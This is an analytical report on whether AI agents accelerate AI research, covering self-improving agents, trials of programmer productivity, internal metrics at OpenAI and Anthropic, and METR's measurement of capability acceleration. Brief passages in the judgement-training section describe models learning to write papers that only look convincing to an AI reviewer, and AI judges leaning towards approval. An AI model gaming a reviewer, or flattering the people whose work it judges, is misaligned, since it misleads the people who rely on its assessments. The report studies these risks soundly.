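In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the first run may have been lucky.

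The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final one divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which makes typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, which leaves money for more attempts.

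The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. This is good evidence that AIDE² found improvements that generalize beyond its own tasks. Progress was uneven, though, and an agent from the middle of the run did best on two of the four.

AIDE² can make better research agents, but there is no good evidence yet that those agents are better at making their own successors. The staff's version was the outer agent throughout the eight days, so the improved agents never took over the job of improving agents. In a separate "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues put the agent from step 47 in the outer role and compared it with the staff's agent, with three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about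 40 for the staff's agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster.

### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the $3,000 study, explain the contrast by how easily an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. They expect quick progress wherever there is a clear signal of success, such as the speed of an AI system. An agent with such a signal can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best, but otherwise more attempts help only if the agent can recognise a good one.

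The $3,000 study fits this explanation well. In the same runs, the agents were good at fixing code that would not run but bad at choosing experiments. Project length does not seem to be the main problem, because an agent with a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app on its own in an earlier trial by some of the same researchers.

The agents in the $3,000 study also failed at tasks that were easy to check. They wrote papers that were too long, although they could have counted the pages, and left money unspent, although they could look up their remaining budget at any time. They also received one negative review after another without changing course. AIDE² and autoresearch automatically reject a change that worsens the score, whereas the agents in the $3,000 study had to decide for themselves how to respond to negative feedback. Some of the success of fixed-score search is therefore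 due to the people who chose the score and wrote the rule for acting on it.

Numerical scores can also be expensive to obtain. It is possible to measure whether one agent is better than another at improving agents, but Srikanth and colleagues say that settling the question would be prohibitively expensive, because every test takes a long series of rewrites and evaluations. A self-improving system would face this question each time it considered putting a new agent in charge.

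*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested the choice of experiments more directly and with newer models. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, estimated how likely each was to pass a threshold set in advance, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. It did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. Proposing and running a set of five cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team.

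The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team. Current models seem able to propose many reasonable next steps but far fewer original ones.

The agents' rankings added little. An agent's top-ranked experiment was also the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first was the favourite only 3 percentage points less often. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 8 points in favour of the first-written experiment to 15 points in favour of the top-ranked one, so the agents may have some useful judgement that the study was too small to detect. Kanke also had no human baseline, and the AI judges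 tended to prefer obvious experiments, which would count against an agent with good but unusual taste.

### Whether training could improve judgement

Kirgis and colleagues consider it possible that the training that made models good at coding might also improve their research judgement. They write that a verifier that reliably judged the quality of research could drive quick progress through RL. The AI reviews in their study raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, which is promising. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

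The AI Scientist's reviewer was tested more fairly, on both accepted and rejected papers, and it approved about half of the rejected ones. A model trained to get high scores from such a reviewer could learn to write papers that only look convincing. Kanke cites other work which found that language models lean strongly towards approval when judging whether research proposals are sound.

Another option is to train on the results of experiments. Some researchers already run every experiment on a list and use the outcomes to train a model that scores hypotheses. Small experiments cost a few dollars each, so this could supply a great many training examples. It also would not depend on anyone's opinion of an untested idea. Even experts' opinions can mislead. In one study, researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once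 researchers had carried the ideas out. However, researchers can learn from an experiment whether a hypothesis was right, but much less about whether it was worth testing.

Judgement may also improve as models become generally more capable. In Kanke's trial, about three in five proposals from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones. METR also found that models had improved at designing evaluations within a year. Neither result shows that a current model could complete a project like those in the $3,000 study, but they are a reason not to treat the failures in that study as permanent.

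Clark instead replies that AI may not need much originality to automate its own development. He accepts that AI systems cannot yet invent ideas as radical as the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But such ideas are rare. In his account, the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. AI systems could improve themselves the same way, though more slowly than if they also had new insights.

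Kapoor and Narayanan agree that agents can speed up narrow, measurable work such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. The disagreement depends largely on how much of frontier AI development has a measurable goal, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know. Even the routine that Clark describes requires some judgement. Autoresearch can try a change to a small model and discard it if it fails, but a company cannot afford hundreds of attempts at its largest training run, so a person or an AI system has to choose which changes to make before the run begins, and choose them well.

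## Studies of programmers who use AI

Programming is the part of AI research where it is easiest to compare people's work with and without AI, because programmers divide their work into separate tasks and the software they use to manage code records what each of them did and when. These comparisons measure how much AI helps a person who is already good at the work, which benchmarks and whole-project trials do not.

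### METR's randomised trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, when coding tools were much weaker than they are now. The 16 programmers recruited for it regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

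Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, they could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they reported how long they had spent, including time on changes that reviewers asked for. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and measured the effect of AI as:

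S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' own predictions.

The developers thought AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. Before the study they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than the length of tasks in general.

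Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI could add little, while the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of how each project worked. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive, since the trial was too small to test them separately. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be one reason it felt faster.

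Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI. A study that measured productivity by lines of code could have reported a large gain from the same tasks.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, and even in 2025 it applied to an unusual group of programmers working on code they knew extremely well. The gap between how fast they thought they worked and their measured speed remains more relevant, because companies still rely on staff surveys to estimate how much AI helps them.

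### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

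METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

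Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of that time. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the experiment measures a saving of only 10%. METR points out that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but those tasks may account for much of the benefit.

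Agents also make it harder to record time, because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. Some participants were unsure how to count those hours.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers could then no longer avoid a ban on AI by withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

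### Felt speed and the value of the work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

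Even an accurate estimate of the speed-up from AI can exceed the gain in value, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. A researcher who would never spend a working day building an interactive dashboard might build one with AI in an hour. This looks like an eightfold speed-up, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the research. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such work "Cadillac tasks". In their model, the gain in value lies between the speed-up on the tasks people would have done without AI and the larger speed-up on the tasks they choose with it.

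For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times. METR checked eight of one staff member's code changes and found that about 47% of the estimated time was for work the person would not have done without AI. METR therefore treats the savings as a rough upper limit on the real gain. The staff members who estimated their own savings all gave lower numbers than the language model did.

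### A company that ordered a doubling

Researchers can study what happens when people start using AI, which avoids having to forbid it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging it adds the changes to the main code.

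The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and continued to grow with use. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

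The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The data do not show how useful the additional code was.

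Reviewing the code became harder. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times the earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, this measure can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

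AI research software shows weaker signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review a pull request if it showed traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a small number of prolific users.

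### Why gains shrink before release

A merged change is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, who was less likely to be using the same tools without the study detecting it. The table shows how much output rose at each stage, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Commits are saved bundles of related changes, and releases are versions packaged for users. The last column also includes agents that work without supervision.

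| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Some of the drop after the first row is probably due to longer code that achieves the same result. But longer code cannot explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

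Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to bottlenecks. For example, a hypothetical team writes 20 changes a week and releases all of them. Its reviewers can handle up to 30 changes a week and its testers up to 24. If AI lets the team write 60 changes a week, code written rises by 200%, code merged by 50% (to 30 changes), and code released by 20% (to 24). Hiring more reviewers would not increase releases, because the testers are already at their limit.

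Real limits are less rigid. Programmers who spend less time writing code can help with testing, and the company that He and colleagues studied kept merging code quickly by having AI do much of the reviewing. But Demirer and colleagues fitted a bottleneck model to their data and found that extra AI output was of little use without more human effort at the later stages.

The combined figures are less reliable than the separate ones because they add up effects on different groups of developers in different years. The averages also give occasional programmers as much weight as full-time ones. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The 62% figure is probably the better guide to professionals. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. Those who adopted Docker, a popular programming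 tool without AI, still had 23% more commits months later, so busy periods could explain some of the apparent effect of AI.

The increase in software also did not lead to more use. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them.

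### What this implies for frontier companies

Only METR's trials assigned AI at random, so they can show what AI caused, but only for the tasks and people in the trials. The other two studies depend on the assumption that, without AI, its users' outcomes would have followed the same trend as the comparison group's.

None of these studies measures the pace of research at a frontier company, where staff can use models before their release. How much this matters depends on why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that gains grew with practice, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models released in the same months. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of Claude Code's first users rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5, while those of the first autocomplete users, whose model did not change, showed no similar rise. This suggests that better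 models were the main cause. If so, people with access to unreleased models may already gain more than outside studies can detect.

The effect of AI also depends on the type of code. At the company that ordered a doubling, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Code for a new experiment may resemble the newer projects more than the mature software in METR's first trial. But counts of commits or releases do not measure the work of running an experiment and interpreting its result.

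Single-task trials also don't measure gains from running several agents at once. In METR's transcript study, the person with the largest time savings had more than two main agents running on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.52.

A frontier company could run a randomised trial on its own staff with its newest model. The trial would probably have a worse selection problem than METR's did, because the staff who gain most from AI would be the least willing to work without it, and banning AI use would slow the company's own research.

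## What AI companies report about their own use of AI in research

OpenAI and Anthropic record how their staff use AI, rather than banning it for some of them, and both published some of these records in 2026. The published records cover real frontier research and, in some cases, models that outsiders could not yet use. Most measure activity, such as how long agents run and how much code they write, and activity can grow much faster than research does.

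### How much the agents run

OpenAI's September 2026 report measured agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

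OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the median had risen to $2,400 a day and running time had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

Use has clearly grown fast, but these numbers are weak evidence of results. The dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, so they can rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly warns against reading the September number as a threefold speed-up. Token counts are an even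 worse measure of productivity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the median researcher is very unlikely to have done 50 times as much research.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents had worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. This ratio covers the whole company, so it does not show that Anthropic's researchers rely on agents twice as much as OpenAI's do. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They conclude that human attention now limits how much the company can use its agents.

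### More code, and how much it is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines merged into production code. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more for all code, including scripts and experiments. The production figure may be too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and programs automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

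AI can write a high share of code while raising productivity only slightly. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to write very low-value code.

Anthropic also counted lines per engineer. The number merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. (The introduction to the same article gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but 2024 makes more sense because output had already started to rise in 2025.)

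Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company says it does not reward people for lines of code, so its engineers have less reason to pad their work than the developers whose employer ordered them to double their output. But some of the code does work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that these would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to this for four years, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of planned work.

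Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note published by METR, argues that the eightfold rise still implies a substantial gain. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa concludes, coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. A simple model from economics shows how a conclusion like this can follow:

Y = C^a × R^(1 − a)

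Here Y is the value of a researcher's work, C is the amount of useful code, R is everything else the researcher does, and a is the share of working time spent on code. In this model, researchers spend the same share of their time on code even when they code faster, so R stays the same and eight times as much useful code multiplies Y by 8^a. The table shows the labour uplift for several values of a. It also covers smaller increases in useful code, since some of the new code may be useless.

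| Increase in useful code | 20% of time on code | 33% of time on code | 50% of time on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

An uplift above two is plausible, but it depends on how much of their time researchers used to spend on code and on how useful today's lines are compared with the old ones. The line count measures neither. If researchers spent a third of their time on code, the uplift reaches two only if every new line is as useful as the old ones were. If they spent half their time on it, the uplift reaches two even if half of today's lines add nothing useful.

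The model also assumes that extra code is useful even if researchers do no more of anything else. If each experiment instead needed a fixed amount of code and AI sped up only the coding, a researcher who used to spend half the week coding could run at most twice as many experiments, and so write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise suggests that people at Anthropic now write code that was not worth the effort before, or that the same work now takes more lines.

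The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than the number of lines of code. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since the company began tracking them in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly. More compute can increase the number of experiments even if researchers work no faster.

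Attendance fell in 2026 at office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This suggests that agents solve many of these problems. The decline is stronger evidence that agents are useful than how long they run, because researchers who still got stuck would presumably keep asking for help.

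### How often the agents succeed

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company's definition of the intern includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction people may give, so the success rates are more informative than the announcement.

For the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed many of the more open-ended ones. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

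The November report gives success rates for work without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure, the agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work in October was probably no more than a few hours, while the estimate for GPT-6 Astra on benchmark tasks is about a work week. OpenAI's agents may not all have used that model, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and real work is also messier than benchmark tasks.

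The rise could also come partly from researchers learning what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and training-run checks rose from 10% to 40% of requests, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, so the doubling doesn't reliably measure how much the models improved. A fairer test would track success on the same kinds of task over time.

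Anthropic reports higher success rates. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The two companies sort tasks differently and use different judges, so the higher rate does not show that Anthropic's agents are better.

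### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI R&D that AI does. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which The Rundown AI describes as Claude completing "most of a task from a broad prompt" under supervision.

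IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index:

1. The company took a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
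4. A separate Claude model assigned an automation level.

The index weights each kind of task by human working time, so the 26% is a share of work, not of the number of tasks. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

Someone still has to prompt Claude, supervise it and decide what to do with the result, so the index doesn't show that Claude could do a quarter of Anthropic's research without people. It also doesn't measure speed. If the weights reflect how long the tasks would take without AI, and people now spent no time on the 26%, the work would take 74% of the original time, or go about 1.35 times as fast. Work on which Claude only collaborates could add a lot to this speedup, while time spent supervising would reduce it.

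The increase since February could also have come from a modest improvement, because a task counts only once it reaches level 4 and many tasks may have been just below that level in February. Claude's ratings of its own contribution may be biased too. A constant bias would affect both the February and August numbers, so it could not easily produce such a large rise, but it could make the 26% too high or too low.

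### Who chooses the direction

For its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by Epoch AI's phases of research. In January, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. Token counts probably understate planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than building one. Still, the small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people continue to set its research priorities.

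The interviews in the November report are more mixed. Researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

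Anthropic tested judgement more systematically, using 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of the session, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The judge rated the model's proposal better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026.

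The 64% figure does not mean that the model has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If, say, one in five research decisions were bad and the rest strong, Mythos Preview would propose something better in about 29% of all cases. A model like this could be useful for suggesting alternatives, but a company that always followed it would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

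In another Anthropic experiment, agents ran a safety project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between them in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, so they did much more than write code on request. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The project was more like those where Autoresearch and AIDE² succeeded, in which agents search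 for a higher score, than like the open-ended projects that agents failed.

### Staff estimates of their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge the effect of AI.

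In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts the fourfold estimate because an uplift that large should visibly affect overall progress. Anthropic said that doubling the pace of progress through more productive staff would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly 40x. Redwood Research guesses that it would take about 5x, if uplift means how much faster each person works. If so, a true fourfold uplift would already bring Anthropic close to doubled progress. Anthropic can more easily defend a high estimate of staff uplift if it also believes that such uplift has little effect on progress.

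In OpenAI's November report, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If this is the most they would give up, they consider 60 people with agents as good as 100 without them, which implies an uplift of about 1.7 if output is proportional to headcount. The implied uplift is lower if people on a large team get in each other's way. It is higher if respondents assumed they would otherwise have older agents rather than none, because the trade would then measure only part of what AI contributes.

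These surveys don't form a trend, because the two companies asked different questions about different models. A rise from one survey to the next could come from better models, more practice using them or a change in wording. To learn how staff estimates change, a company would have to ask comparable groups of staff the same question at regular intervals.

### Incentives and outside checks

Both companies choose what to measure and when to publish it. They also sell the agents whose usefulness they report, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so they have a reason to prefer impressive numbers. Both still disclose the main weaknesses in their data. OpenAI says that the amount of code is hard to interpret and that its data cover most but not all agent use.

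Companies can also have an incentive to underestimate uplift when they have to judge whether automated research makes their models dangerous. In May 2026 METR reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey the report cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

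Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the 26% figure. The public may still not see the evidence. When METR assessed the company in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

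## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

A company can write more code and run more experiments without its models improving any faster. Checking whether progress has sped up requires measuring how capable each new model is and comparing the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. METR did this for Anthropic in an assessment published on 5 November 2026, and also asked how much of any acceleration came from AI itself.

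### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

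METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores from Anthropic's records.

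### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor way to measure progress over several years. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, and developers often test their models on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which starts from this formula:

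score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve has the same S-shape as the one METR uses for time horizons, but difficulty is estimated from the models' scores rather than from how long people take to do the tasks.

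The formula lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 2. Model A scores 50% on the first. Model B scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second, and model C scores 88% on the second. A score of 88% means a model is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, so B is one unit above A, and C is one unit above B. C is therefore two units above A, although they have no benchmark in common.

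Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best matched all the scores at once. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, Epoch AI sets its published scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Across 53 models, the index has a correlation of 0.93 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. This is reassuring because the votes don't depend on the benchmarks.

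Fithian points out that the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon, because a point does not correspond to any amount of human work. Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by roughly the same factor. If this relationship holds, steady growth in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon, and doubling the slope of the index halves the horizon's doubling time.

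A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect how fast a company's models seem to improve. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index.

### Estimating a change of slope

To detect an acceleration, researchers plot the capability of each leading model against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The acceleration is the ratio of the slopes:

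acceleration = slope after the breakpoint / slope before it

According to *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026), the later line in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year. A 1.9-fold acceleration implies that the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year.

A company releases only a few leading models a year, so a couple of unusual scores can make the rate of progress appear to change. Ho and colleagues tested how reliably their method detects an acceleration by simulating benchmark results. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

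The same method, applied to real data from the whole industry, found a breakpoint in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The rate of progress on benchmarks had therefore roughly doubled once before, when agents were too weak to do much AI research.

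### About twice the earlier rate

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how the estimate depends on the method.

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
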